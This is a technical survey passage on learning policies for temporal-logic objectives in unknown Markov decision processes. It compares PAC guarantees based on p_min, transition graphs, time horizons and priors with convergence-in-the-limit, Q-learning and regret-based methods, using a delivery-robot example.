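The restriction to absolute liveness seriously limits the method's use for safety requirements. The method can handle any satisfiable formula φ by learning F φ instead, but this changes the requirement. For example, G ¬*stairs* becomes FG ¬*stairs*, which a robot satisfies after any number of falls, as long as it eventually stops falling. The method also doesn't apply to the delivery robot's building, because a robot that falls down the stairs there can never get back up.

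## Guarantees that rest on knowledge of the environment

A learner can have a PAC guarantee for a non-finitary formula if it is given information that bounds how rare or how slow the decisive events in its environment can be. Several algorithms rely on a lower bound on p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability. Others rely on the graph of possible transitions, the time that runs take to settle into their long-term behaviour, or a probability distribution over environments. These kinds of knowledge differ greatly in how many samples they save and in how easily an engineer could obtain them.

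### A lower limit on p_min

Suppose the robot is parked in a bay that is either level or slopes towards the stairs, and it knows that every possible transition in the building has a probability of at least 0.01. If the bay slopes, the chance that the robot stays put for n steps is at most 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 0.01 at n = 459. After 459 uneventful steps, the robot can therefore rule out a slope with 99% confidence. In general, a learner that accepts an error probability of δ′ can rule out an unseen transition after

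n ≥ ln(δ′) / ln(1 − p_min)

visits. This is roughly (1/p_min) · ln(1/δ′), in line with the lower bound for the mirror-image environments.

*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) gave the first method with statistical guarantees for MDPs and properties without a time limit. Its learner, which can only sample the environment, computes a lower and an upper bound on the best probability of reaching a target. The method is far too slow to use because it collects a huge batch of samples before it changes any estimate. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) calculated that this batch exceeds a billion steps for a toy model that ends in a goal or a trap with equal probability, and is about 10³³⁸ steps for a benchmark with 272 states.

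Ashok and colleagues made the approach practical by keeping a model of the environment and updating the bounds after only a few samples. For each state s and action a, the learner counts how often each next state t has followed. Writing #(s, a) for the number of tries and #(s, a, t) for the number that led to t, it computes a cautious estimate of each transition probability:

P̂(s, a, t) = max(0, #(s, a, t)/#(s, a) − c), where c = √( ln(1/δ′) / (2 · #(s, a)) ).

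With probability at least 1 − δ′, this estimate does not exceed the true probability. Since the cautious estimates add up to less than 1, some probability is left over. The lower bound L treats the remainder as certain failure and the upper bound U treats it as certain success:

L(s, a) = Σ P̂(s, a, t) · L(t)

U(s, a) = Σ P̂(s, a, t) · U(t) + 1 − Σ P̂(s, a, t)

For example, suppose the robot tries a new route five times and reaches the office once and the bottom of the stairs four times. With δ′ = 0.1, the margin c is 0.48, so the cautious estimates are 0 for the office and 0.32 for the stairs. The upper bound on the route's chance of success is therefore 0.68. If the true chance of success is one half, 500 tries narrow the bounds to about 0.45 and 0.55.

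End components can keep the upper bound stuck at 1, as in a known environment, but they are harder for a learner to merge than for a planner. The learner can't establish with certainty that it has found an end component, because a rare exit may still be undiscovered. If it lowers the upper bound before finding an exit that leads to the office, the bound will be wrong. The learner of Ashok and colleagues therefore waits until it has made n tries of every action that seems to stay inside the component, with n from the formula above. It then lowers the upper bound of every state in the component to that of the best exit, or to 0 if there is no exit and no target inside. It uses the same test to detect and abandon simulated runs that are looping.

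The learner must divide the permitted error δ among all possible transitions. An action has at most 1/p_min possible outcomes, so each transition's share is δ multiplied by p_min and divided by the number of state–action pairs. With 1,000 pairs, δ = 0.01 and p_min = 0.01, the share is 10⁻⁷, and the number of visits needed to rule out an exit rises from 459 to 1,604.

Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmark problems, five of which were two-player games. They tested a second version that is also given the number of possible outcomes of each action. These are the bounds for four of the problems.

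| Benchmark | States | True probability | Bounds with p_min only | Bounds with p_min and outcome counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pacman | 498 | 0.5511 | 0.5477 to 0.5564 | 0.5508 to 0.5514 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.1083 | 0.0694 to 0.2404 | 0.1039 to 0.1133 |
| wlan | 2,954 | 1 | 0.1332 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.4968 to 0.5025 |

With p_min alone, the gap between the bounds fell below 0.1 on six of the 16 problems, and the learner made no progress on five. With the outcome counts, the gap fell below 0.01 on 15. The counts help because a learner that has seen every outcome of an action no longer needs hundreds of visits to rule out another outcome. It can also assign the leftover probability to the best known outcome, instead of assuming that this probability leads to certain success.

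These algorithms solve reachability, but Brázdil and colleagues show how to extend theirs to LTL, and Perez and colleagues note that the method of Ashok and colleagues should extend in the same way. With a deterministic automaton, every transition of the product has the same probability as the corresponding environment transition, so a bound on the environment's p_min also holds for the product.

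The limit has to be correct, though. Suppose the bay slopes so gently that the robot rolls away with probability 0.001 per step, but the robot still assumes that p_min is 0.01. With probability 0.63, it doesn't roll in its first 459 steps, so it concludes that the bay is level and parks there for good, where it will eventually fall with probability 1.

Even with a correct limit, a learner can need impractically many steps. Suppose the robot has to get through a corridor of 40 sections to reach two doors, one leading to the office and the other to the stairs. At each section it moves on with probability 1/2 and otherwise slides back to the start. Getting through takes an average of 2⁴¹ − 2 steps, or about 2.2 trillion. A robot that knows the right door still satisfies F *office* with probability 1 if it keeps trying, but a learner has to get through the corridor to find out which door is right.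 Here p_min is 1/2, the most favourable value it can have in an environment with any randomness. Knowing p_min and the number of states lets us fix a sufficient sample size in advance, but that size can grow exponentially with the number of states.

Ashok and colleagues prove two theorems about their algorithm. By the first, the bounds are correct with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the user stops the algorithm, however wide they still are. By the second, a suitable schedule of simulations eventually brings the gap between the bounds below any chosen ε, but that schedule is infeasibly long. The proof of the second theorem also requires slightly wider error margins than the practical algorithm uses, and they say it is unclear whether the practical version always converges.

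### The graph and a time horizon

Knowing exactly which transitions are possible can provide a guarantee that no number of samples can. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, the graph of possible transitions is enough to find one, because whether a policy succeeds with probability 1 doesn't depend on how likely each possible transition is.

When the best satisfaction probability is below 1, knowing the graph is not enough for a PAC guarantee. We can see why by slightly changing the mirror-image environments so that each action in g can lead to either the goal h or the trap q, and otherwise leaves the agent in g.

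| Action in g | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | To h with probability 0.9p, to q with 0.1p | To h with probability 0.1p, to q with 0.9p |
| a₂ | To h with probability 0.1p, to q with 0.9p | To h with probability 0.9p, to q with 0.1p |

The two environments have the same graph. The best policy reaches h with probability 0.9 in both, by always choosing a₁ in environment 1 and a₂ in environment 2. A policy that leaves g on a₁ with probability x has the value 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) in environment 1 and 0.1x + 0.9(1 − x) in environment 2. The two values add up to 1, so at least one is no more than 0.5, and for ε below 0.4 no policy is ε-optimal in both environments. The argument for the original pair then gives the same lower bound of about 1/p samples, so a learner that knows the graph but not p still can't choose a sufficient number of samples in advance.

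Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, add a time horizon T. From every starting state, the optimal policy's probability of reaching an accepting end component within T steps must be at most ε below its probability of ever reaching one. In the table above, the best action reaches h within t steps with probability 0.9 · (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ), so T is about (1/p) · ln(0.9/ε). With ε = 0.1, T is about 2.2/p. A learner that knows T therefore knows roughly how small p can be.

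Their algorithm adapts R-max, a standard method for ordinary rewards. It counts a state as known once it has estimated all of that state's transition probabilities accurately enough, and it treats reaching an unknown state as success. The best policy under this assumption either performs nearly as well as the optimal policy or has a good chance of reaching an unknown state, which lets the algorithm learn about that state. Once every state is known, the algorithm outputs a policy that is within 3ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

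Fu and Topcu point out that the required accuracy, ε divided by T and by the number of environment states, does not depend on the size of the automaton. A formula with a larger automaton takes longer to compute with, but it needs more samples only if it increases T. The weakness is T, which Ashok and colleagues observe can be exponential in the size of the environment, as it is for the corridor.

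Later papers disagree about what Fu and Topcu assume. Alur and colleagues and Perez and colleagues both say that the algorithm needs to know which transitions have non-zero probability. Ashok and colleagues instead list the horizon, the number of states and the ability to restart simulations in any state. Fu and Topcu's paper supports both accounts. The algorithm's inputs include T but not the graph. However, the central lemma compares the true environment with a learned model that has the same graph, and the main proof assumes that the learner has identified the graph by the time all states are known.

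The guarantee needs that assumption. In Alur and colleagues' proof for safety, one of two parking bays slopes very slightly, and the best policy is either to stay or to move once. T = 1 is a correct horizon in both buildings, however slight the slope. Knowing T therefore doesn't help the learner, and the impossibility proof still applies. Knowing the graph solves the problem immediately, because a level bay has no transition to the stairs. Fu and Topcu's theorem is best read as requiring both the graph and T.

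In their experiments, no move was rare enough for this to matter. On an eight-state example with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the policy was optimal from step 204,468, but the algorithm needed 274,968 steps to confirm it. With ε = 0.05, it stopped after 55,321 steps with a policy 0.00445 worse than the best. On a 100-cell grid with four kinds of terrain, a robot had to patrol three places and avoid obstacles. The algorithm found the optimal policy in 155,089 steps, which took 27 minutes, mostly spent searching for end components.

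### The recurrence time

Perez and colleagues replace the graph and the horizon with one number, the ε-recurrence time. Under a fixed policy, every run eventually enters a set of states that it cannot leave, and it keeps visiting every state in that set. The ε-recurrence time of the policy is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state in such a set at least twice. The ε-recurrence time of an MDP is the largest such T over all deterministic memoryless policies.

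Because this maximum includes bad policies, T also reflects hazards that the optimal policy avoids. A robot that stays in a sloping bay eventually rolls to the bottom of the stairs. If it rolls with probability r per step, T must be at least about (1/r) · ln(1/ε), which is three million steps for ε = 0.05 and r = 10⁻⁶. With the same ε, knowing that T is at most 1,000 rules out any slope with r below about 0.003. A bound on Fu and Topcu's horizon would not rule out such slopes, since that horizon concerns only the optimal policy.

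The algorithm, called ω-PAC, receives T, ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, and works on the product MDP as follows:

1. Mark every state–action pair as unknown. In the learner's model, an unknown pair leads to an extra state that counts as success.
2. Compute an optimal policy for this model.
3. Follow the policy for T steps from the start state of the real environment and record the transitions.
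4. Mark a pair as known once it has k recorded transitions, and use their observed frequencies in the model.
5. Stop and output the policy if it can meet only known pairs within T steps. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

With N states and K actions in the product, Perez and colleagues set

k = ln(2NK/δ) / (2 · (ε/(NT))²), rounded up.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this makes every estimated probability accurate to within ε/(NT). An error of that size in each of N transitions, repeated over T steps, changes the probability of any T-step event by at most ε. The recurrence time links these T steps to the infinite run, because with probability at least 1 − ε, the run will stay in the set of states where it has settled by step T. After accounting for all the errors, Perez and colleagues prove that the final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

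They also bound the number of steps during which the current policy is more than 9ε below the best. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, this number is at most

Õ( |S|³ · |A| · T³ / ε⁴ ),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. Each of the |S||A| pairs needs k visits, and k grows with |S|²T²/ε². For each of these visits, the proof allows a number of runs proportional to 1/ε², and every run lasts T steps.

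The constants are large even for a tiny problem. In the gridworld that Perez and colleagues tested, the agent has to visit two cells infinitely often without entering a trap. Each move takes it in one of two directions with probability 0.4 each and leaves it where it is with probability 0.2. The product has 12 states and four actions, and T is 19. With ε = 1/20 and δ = 1/10,

k = ln(960) / (2 · (0.05/228)²) ≈ 71 million.

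All 48 pairs together can need 3.4 billion samples, and the bound on the number of steps with a bad policy is about 13 trillion. Since 6ε is 0.3, the result is only guaranteed to be within 30 percentage points of the best. Guaranteeing a gap of at most five points would require ε = 1/120 and at least 2.6 billion samples per pair.

The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy it produced was optimal. Perez and colleagues conclude that k may be needlessly large in practice. They also varied k on a chain of eight states, running each value 20 times, and found that a small k was typically enough.

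A user who knows p_min but not T can use another of their results:

T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

For the gridworld, p_min is 0.2 and the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁰, about a billion times the true value of 19. The derivation assumes the worst possible layout, in which seeing all the states requires 12 consecutive moves that each have probability 0.2. Such a sequence succeeds about four times in a billion attempts. Since k grows with T², using this bound instead of 19 raises the requirement from 71 million samples per pair to about 10²⁶. Some environments, such as the corridor, are that slow, and knowing p_min is not enough to distinguish them from faster ones like the gridworld.

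Checking a finished policy with the recurrence time takes far fewer samples. Perez and colleagues sketch a method that runs the policy for T steps at a time and counts the runs that have settled in an accepting set. After ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, the observed fraction is within 2ε of the true satisfaction probability, with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 1/20, δ = 1/10 and T = 19, this takes 600 runs, or 11,400 steps. An engineer could therefore train a policy by any method and check it with less than a hundred-thousandth of the 3.4 billion samples, though the check would not show whether a better policy exists.

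### The expected distance to the target

For reachability objectives, a learner can get a guarantee with less knowledge of the environment. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, give an algorithm with a PAC guarantee for learners that know the expected conditional distance (ECD). This is roughly the average number of steps a good policy takes to reach the target, counting only the runs that reach it. They also prove lower bounds showing that a PAC guarantee requires this information.

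The ECD can be used to set a deadline for a task with no time limit. Suppose the successful runs of an optimal policy take L steps on average. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction L/H of them take more than H steps. If H = 2L/ε, a deadline of H steps therefore lowers the policy's satisfaction probability by at most ε/2. "Reach the office within H steps" is a finitary objective, which is learnable. If the fire door on the detour is open one step in a hundred, L is about 100, and for ε = 0.05 the deadline is 4,000 steps.

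*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends the idea to games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. The number of samples is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the ECD, 1/ε and 1/δ. Each player runs its own algorithm and sees the current state only on its own turn, so neither can build a full model of the environment. Instead, the players work backwards from the deadline. For each state and number of elapsed steps, they try the available actions repeatedly and keep the one that does best.

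Both players have to cooperate during training. If a person who will later obstruct the robot holds every door open while it learns, the robot never finds out what happens when the doors are shut. Asadi and colleagues use a similar example to show that a player cannot learn against an opponent who is already hostile during training.

The ECD does not directly cover other LTL formulas. For F *office*, the robot can recognise the target when it arrives. For G ¬*stairs*, the target in the product is a set of states where the robot can stay safe for ever, which the learner has to identify. In the buildings with two parking bays, a level bay is at most one step away, yet no PAC guarantee is possible without further knowledge. An engineer who wants to use the ECD for safety therefore also needs the graph or a limit on p_min.

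### Sampling from any state

Perez and colleagues report that Voloshin and others used a generative model in a 2022 LTL algorithm with PAC guarantees. The method estimates the transition probabilities, finds the accepting end components of the estimated model, and then computes a policy that reaches them, according to *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026).

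Sampling from any state can't be enough for such a guarantee, because the impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues holds even for learners that can do this. The learner also needs something that rules out very rare transitions, such as a lower bound on p_min. The generative model lets the learner sample from the states that matter without first having to reach them. In the corridor example, the learner can start at the two doors and find the right one with a single sample instead of two trillion steps.

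### A prior over environments

Hau and Abate start from a prior, a probability distribution over the environments the agent might be in. The agent updates this distribution after every transition. To choose an action, it runs many simulations in environments drawn from the current distribution, tracks the state of the automaton in each, and stops a simulation early when the formula can no longer come true. Planning this way makes the agent explore, because an action that reveals something useful leads to better decisions later.

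If the prior over environments is known, a weaker PAC guarantee is always possible, in which the failure probability δ is averaged over environments as well as samples. There is always a positive p₀ such that p_min falls below p₀ with probability at most δ/2. The learner can assume that p_min is at least p₀ and run an algorithm for known p_min, allowing it a failure probability of δ/2. The learner has no guarantee in environments where this assumption is false.

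For requirements on infinite runs, the shape of the prior can matter more than the data. Hau and Abate use Dirichlet distributions for environments with finitely many states, which is the usual choice because the update only involves counting. The simplest case for the parked robot is a prior under which every value of r between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n uneventful steps, the robot's probability of staying put for another H steps is

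(n + 1) / (n + 1 + H).

This tends to 0 as H grows, so the posterior probability that the robot will eventually fall remains 1, however long it has stood still. This happens because the prior gives probability 0 to r = 0. If the prior instead gives probability 1/2 to a level bay and spreads the rest evenly, then after 98 uneventful steps the posterior probability that the bay is level, and that the robot can stay there safely for ever, is 0.99. Hau and Abate's planner is less exposed to this problem because it maximises a discounted reward and looks only a limited number of steps ahead, but this also means that its objective is not exactly the satisfaction probability.

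### When an engineer could justify each assumption

An engineer cannot establish a lower bound on p_min from the learner's own data. If a fixed number of samples could confirm such a bound in every environment, the learner could then run the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues, which would contradict the impossibility theorem. The bound has to be justified by the system's design, physics or other records. Palasamudram and colleagues avoid the need for a known bound by guessing smaller and smaller values, but their algorithm has no way to check whether its current guess is small enough.

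A limit on p_min is easiest to defend where people have designed the randomness, as in a network protocol that tosses coins to decide how long a device waits before it sends again. Ashok and colleagues also give the examples of chemical reactions, whose rates usually have known bounds, and models written for the verification tool PRISM, where a user can read the limit off the text. A limit is much harder to defend for wear, spills or collisions. A cautious engineer can choose a very low limit, and the only drawback is needing more samples. But with p_min = 10⁻⁶, ruling out a transition from a single state and action at 99% confidence takes 4.6 million visits in which it never occurs. A robot that makes one step per second would need 53 days.

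The graph is a reasonable assumption for software, board games and machines whose designers decided which states can follow which. In a building, it amounts to a list of everything that could go wrong, and both omissions and false entries can lead to mistakes. The robot may park on a slope if the list omits a possible roll towards the stairs, or abandon a safe bay if the list includes a roll that can't happen.

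Overestimating a time limit is safe, because the only drawback is that learning needs more samples. Delivery records could support a value for the ECD or for Fu and Topcu's horizon. However, they describe the policies already in use, and the best policy may be slower, just as the detour is slower than the stairwell. The recurrence time has to cover the slowest consequence of the worst policy. An engineer might know this time for a game that ends within a hundred moves, but is unlikely to know it for a robot whose brakes wear out over several years.

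A generative model is usually a simulator, since nobody can place a physical robot in every state thousands of times. The guarantee then applies to the simulator. It carries over to the robot's real environment only if the simulator has exactly the same possible transitions, because LTL objectives are not robust.

A prior suits a manufacturer with records from thousands of similar buildings. The resulting guarantee holds for the average building, so a customer whose stairwell is unlike the others can't rely on it.

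## Learning that is correct only in the limit

A learner that never has to stop can find an optimal policy without knowing p_min, the graph or a time horizon. Palasamudram and colleagues prove this for reachability with an algorithm that tries smaller and smaller guesses for p_min. But nobody can tell when the learner has found an optimal policy. Its current policy may be optimal or useless, and its records may not be enough to determine which. Other methods report a number during training, such as a bound on the average shortfall so far or on the current policy's distance from the best, but these numbers either depend on a known p_min or may be uninformative.

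### Guessing p_min in stages

The algorithm works in stages k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In stage k, it sets its guess for p_min, the accuracy ε and the failure probability δ all to 2⁻ᵏ, and then does the following:

1. Simulate N_k runs from the start state, mostly choosing the actions that looked best in the previous stage but acting at random with a fixed probability μ. A run ends when it reaches the target or seems stuck in an end component.
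2. Merge every end component in the record. A transition counts as impossible if it has failed to appear in enough tries for the current guess.
3. Compute lower and upper value bounds for the merged model by bounded value iteration.
4. Output an optimal memoryless policy for that model.

The transition counts carry over to the next stage, but the value bounds start afresh, so that early mistakes don't persist.

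Suppose the stairwell route in the building succeeds with probability 0.9 and the fire door on the detour is open one step in a hundred, so the true p_min is 0.01. The guess first drops below this value in stage 7, when it is 1/128. From then on, the methods for a known p_min apply, and each stage k outputs a 2⁻ᵏ-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

Near-optimal policies eventually have to be exactly optimal as ε shrinks, by the same gap argument that Le and colleagues use. The example has two deterministic memoryless policies, which satisfy the objective with probabilities 1 and 0.9. From stage 4 onwards, ε is smaller than the gap of 0.1, so only the detour is ε-optimal. Both conditions therefore hold from stage 7 onwards.

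The last step uses the Borel–Cantelli lemma. If the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. The failure probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … add up to 1, and the few stages before the guess is small enough add only a finite amount. So with probability 1 the learner produces only finitely many bad policies. In the example, the chance that any stage from 7 onwards fails is at most 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/64. A constant δ would not be enough, because a learner with δ = 0.1 in every stage could keep producing a bad policy in one stage out of ten forever.

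Palasamudram and colleagues consider this stronger than the result of Le and colleagues, which they describe as convergence in value only. However, the argument by Le and colleagues also implies that every policy from some round onwards is optimal.

The algorithm receives the target states as an input. For a general LTL formula, the targets are the accepting end components of the product, which the learner must first identify from an incomplete record of transitions. A guarantee in the limit can still hold, because if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, it will eventually observe every possible transition with probability 1, and the targets it identifies will be correct from then on.

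### Why the learner cannot announce success

The decisive stage depends on p_min and on the gap between the best policy and the next best, and the learner knows neither. The gap can be small even when p_min is large. Two routes that each depend on twenty coin tosses can differ in success probability by only 2⁻²⁰, and the learner then has to reach stage 21 to tell them apart.

Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gap for environments whose probabilities are fractions. A policy's values solve a system of linear equations, so they are themselves fractions, with denominators that cannot exceed a certain size q. Two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/q² apart. If D is the largest common denominator needed for any one action's probabilities, the gap is at least

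(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

The two-route building has three relevant states, two actions and D = 100, so the formula gives about 4 × 10⁻³⁰. That would put the decisive stage at 98 instead of 7. In any case, a user who knew D could work out a limit on p_min directly instead of guessing.

No test can detect the decisive stage in every environment, because a learner that could stop there would have the PAC guarantee that the impossibility theorem rules out. For example, a parked robot that has never moved has the same records whether its bay is level, in which case staying is right, or slopes very gently, in which case staying is wrong.

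The value bounds are reliable only if the guess for p_min is small enough. In the mirror-image environment for F h, suppose neither action has yet led out of g. The state then looks like an end component without a target, so the algorithm merges it and sets both bounds to 0, although the true value is 1.

### Nine benchmarks

Palasamudram and colleagues ran an implementation ten times on each of nine standard verification models, with a limit of 36 hours per run. The policies reached their final quality at a median of stage 2, though the slowest model, pacman, needed seven stages. On a model of dining philosophers, the value bounds began to converge only around stage 16, long after the policy had settled.

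These runs do not test the theorem itself, because the N_k in the proof is, in the paper's words, "astronomically large". The proof allows an estimation error to grow by a factor of 2ᵏ at every step of a run. For the two-route building, its formula requires more than 10^1,600 observations of each transition in stage 7. The implementation instead lets N_k grow with k² and with the number of states found so far, and it takes extra samples at suspected end components. It stops when the gap between the bounds shrinks by no more than a set amount. With those changes, the proof no longer covers the individual stages, and the stopping rule is a heuristic.

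### Q-learning without a discount

The staged algorithm has to store a model of the environment. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, present a model-free alternative called Quasar. It fixes the value of target states at 1 and of all other terminal states at 0, starts everything else at 0, and after each step from s to s′ makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

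This is ordinary Q-learning with no intermediate rewards and γ = 1. Discounted Q-learning converges because each exact update shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, but this argument fails when γ = 1.

Chang and Bansal replace the discount with the time a run takes to end. Let T(s) be the largest expected number of steps, over all policies, from s to a terminal state. Every step uses up one unit of this time, so for any action a,

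Σ P(s, a, s′) · T(s′) ≤ T(s) − 1.

Now measure the error at each state as a multiple of T(s), and let E be the largest such multiple. After an exact update, the error at s is at most E · (T(s) − 1), so the largest multiple shrinks by a factor of at most

β = 1 − 1/max T(s).

In the two-route building, the slowest policy always takes the detour and needs 100 steps on average, so β is 0.99. If the door opened once in a million steps, β would be 0.999999. A slow environment is therefore still slow to learn. But β appears only in the proof, and unlike a discount factor it doesn't change the answer, because the estimates converge to the true probabilities however rarely the door opens.

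In practice, each update uses a single sampled successor instead of an exact average. The resulting noise averages out if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as one over the number of tries. Then, with probability 1, the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, eventually becomes optimal and stays optimal.

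The robot's training policy never becomes optimal, because it keeps exploring. If the robot acts at random one time in ten and otherwise takes the detour, it occasionally wanders past the stairwell while waiting for the door, which lowers its probability of reaching the office from 1 to 0.92. The policy followed in the staged algorithm's simulated runs never becomes optimal either, because its exploration rate μ is also fixed.

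Quasar's published stopping test doesn't reliably detect success either. It ends training when no estimate changes by more than a threshold during an episode. If the robot falls in its first episode, every estimate stays at 0, so training ends. In their experiments, Chang and Bansal instead stopped runs by comparing the estimates with precomputed true values, which a real learner doesn't have.

### Memory and samples

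Quasar stores one estimate and one counter for each state–action pair, so its memory use is proportional to |S||A|. A full table of transition probabilities has |S|²|A| entries. The largest benchmark, rabin.3, has 45,636 state–action pairs, and its full table would have about 1.3 billion entries. However, only 137,802 of those transitions are possible, and a model-based learner needs to store only the ones it has seen, so Quasar saves much less memory on this benchmark than the formulas suggest.

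A variant of Quasar stores each episode and then applies its updates in reverse order. The first update of a pair has step size 1, so a single backward pass can carry the target's value to the start state. On firewire, where the target is 76 steps away, the version that updates immediately still had an error of 1 after 280 million samples, while the reversed version needed only 215 samples.

Chang and Bansal compared this variant with the implementation of the staged algorithm, which they scored by the midpoint of its two bounds. The table also lists the number of samples after which Palasamudram and colleagues found that the policies themselves had settled.

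| Benchmark | Best probability | Staged: policy settled | Staged: midpoint within 0.01 | Quasar: estimate within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 1 | 55 | 28 million | 5 |
| rabin.3 | 1 | 453,868 | 930 million | 7 |
| consensus.2 | 1 | 397,467 | Not in 36 hours | 100 |
| firewire | 1 | 3.4 million | Not in 36 hours | 215 |
| pacman | 0.551 | 10 million | Not in 36 hours | 10,000 |
| csma | 0.5 | 569 million | Not in 36 hours | 10 million |
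| zeroconf | 0.00002 | 11,732 | Not in 36 hours | 1 |

(Some of these names also appear among the benchmarks of Ashok and colleagues, but with other targets or sizes.)

Quasar is faster by either measure, but the margin depends heavily on the measure. Scoring by the midpoint puts the staged algorithm at a disadvantage. When the true value is 1, the midpoint comes within 0.01 of it only after the lower bound has risen to 0.98, which amounts to a proof that the policy is good, whereas Quasar's estimate is a guess with no such proof.

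Most of the benchmarks are also too easy to show which learners are good and which are bad. Six of the nine have a best probability of 1, and Chang and Bansal explain Quasar's speed on them with a theorem that requires every reachable terminal state to be a target. If that condition holds, every policy is optimal, because without end components every run must end in a terminal state, and therefore in a target. On zeroconf, the starting estimate of 0 is already within 0.00002 of the answer, and Quasar's final error was still 0.00002. On the other two, pacman and csma, Quasar's lead over the settled policies is about a thousandfold and about sixtyfold, respectively.

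### What merging end components requires

Quasar's proof assumes no end components among the non-terminal states. Otherwise a run might never end, and T(s) would be infinite. The assumption matters for the algorithm too. Suppose the fire door never opens, so the robot can reach the office only by the stairwell route, which succeeds with probability 0.9. The robot can also drive to the charger and wait there. Its first trip past the stairwell succeeds, which sets the estimate for that route to 1. The robot later goes to the charger and leaves again, so leaving the charger also gets the value 1. On its next visit it waits, and waiting gets the value 1 too.

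That last estimate can never fall, because each update compares waiting with the best action at the charger, and waiting is itself an action there with value 1. The stairwell estimate settles at 0.9, while the estimate for driving to the charger approaches 1. The greedy policy then sends the robot to the charger, where it waits forever and never delivers anything.

Chang and Bansal call the assumption "a building block" rather than a restriction, since a standard procedure merges each end component into a single state. In the example, merging the hall and the charger removes the problem, because it leaves one state whose only exit is the stairwell. But the procedure needs the graph of possible transitions. Chang and Bansal applied it to csma, pacman and zeroconf before learning began, using the complete models. A learner in an unknown building can't do this, or even check whether the assumption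 holds, because it may not have discovered a rare exit yet.

The assumption is therefore harmless for planning but strong for learning. A learner could still make merging work in the limit by recording the transitions it has seen, merging the apparent end components, and restarting its estimates whenever a new transition appeared. It would also need resets to escape from places where a run never ends. With probability 1 the record would eventually be complete, and Quasar's proof would apply from then on. But storing the graph would give up part of the memory saving, and the learner couldn't tell when its record was complete. Chang and Bansal do not build such a learner, and they name general MDPs as the most pressing next step.

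### Counting the losses along the way

None of these results limits how badly the learner does before it succeeds. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, give a guarantee about the training period itself. If the learner follows policy π_k in episode k, its regret after K episodes is

R(K) = Σ (V* − V(π_k)),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K. A learner is regret-free if the average R(K)/K tends to 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of their algorithm grows no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors.

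The main algorithm handles tasks of the form "reach the goal and avoid the bad states". It keeps a range of plausible values for the transition probabilities and follows the policy that would do best if the most favourable values in the range were true. If those values are accurate, the policy is good, and if they aren't, the robot soon collects data that narrow the range. Each episode has a deadline, chosen so that in the optimistic model the chance of missing it in episode k is at most 1/√k. A robot that enters a bad state goes back to the start and continues. Each episode that misses the deadline adds at most 1 to the regret, and the proof shows that only about √K of the K episodes do so.

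For a general formula, the learner must first find out which transitions are possible, and this requires a known lower bound on p_min. It then treats accepting end components as the goal and the others as bad. The printed test for acceptance is too strict because it checks only the largest end components. For FG *charger*, it rejects the component that contains both the hall and the charger, although the robot could stay at the charger. Searching for smaller components inside the large ones would fix this.

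Majumdar and colleagues call the graph-learning step polynomial, but their bound contains 1/p_min raised to twice the number of states. They tested the main algorithm on a grid with 17 states, four actions and a p_min of 0.1, for which the bound exceeds 10⁷⁰ steps. In these tests, they skipped the graph-learning step and assumed that the graph was known.

The user can use the regret bound to decide when to stop training. Once the bound on R(K)/K falls below ε, a policy picked at random from those used so far has an expected shortfall of at most ε relative to the best policy. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the algorithm is given a limit on p_min. But on the same grid with δ = 0.1, the first term of the bound alone stays above 0.1 for about three billion episodes, even if every deadline is as short as the algorithm allows. In the experiment, by contrast, the measured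 regret dropped within the first few episodes.

### Is low regret weaker than convergence?

The two groups disagree about which guarantee is better. Palasamudram and colleagues call regret-free guarantees significantly weaker because they allow infinitely many non-optimal policies. A learner that sends the robot down the stairs in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is regret-free, since its regret over K episodes is about √K, but it never stops making the mistake. Majumdar and colleagues object that guarantees in the limit give no information about performance during learning. A learner with such a guarantee may output useless policies for a billion years before it converges.

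Both objections are correct, but they concern different things. If the values of the policies converge to V*, their average shortfall also tends to 0, so being regret-free is by itself a weaker property than convergence. The explicit √K bound is not weaker, because no convergence proof discussed here implies a similar bound. However, the regret bound requires a limit on p_min, which the staged algorithm doesn't need.

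Regret measures the policies that the learner follows during training, while convergence concerns only those it outputs. The exploring robot that reaches the office with probability 0.92 loses 0.08 per episode forever, so its regret grows in proportion to K even though its output policy is optimal. These failures are harmless in a simulator, but regret is the more relevant measure if the robot learns in a real building, where it physically falls during training.

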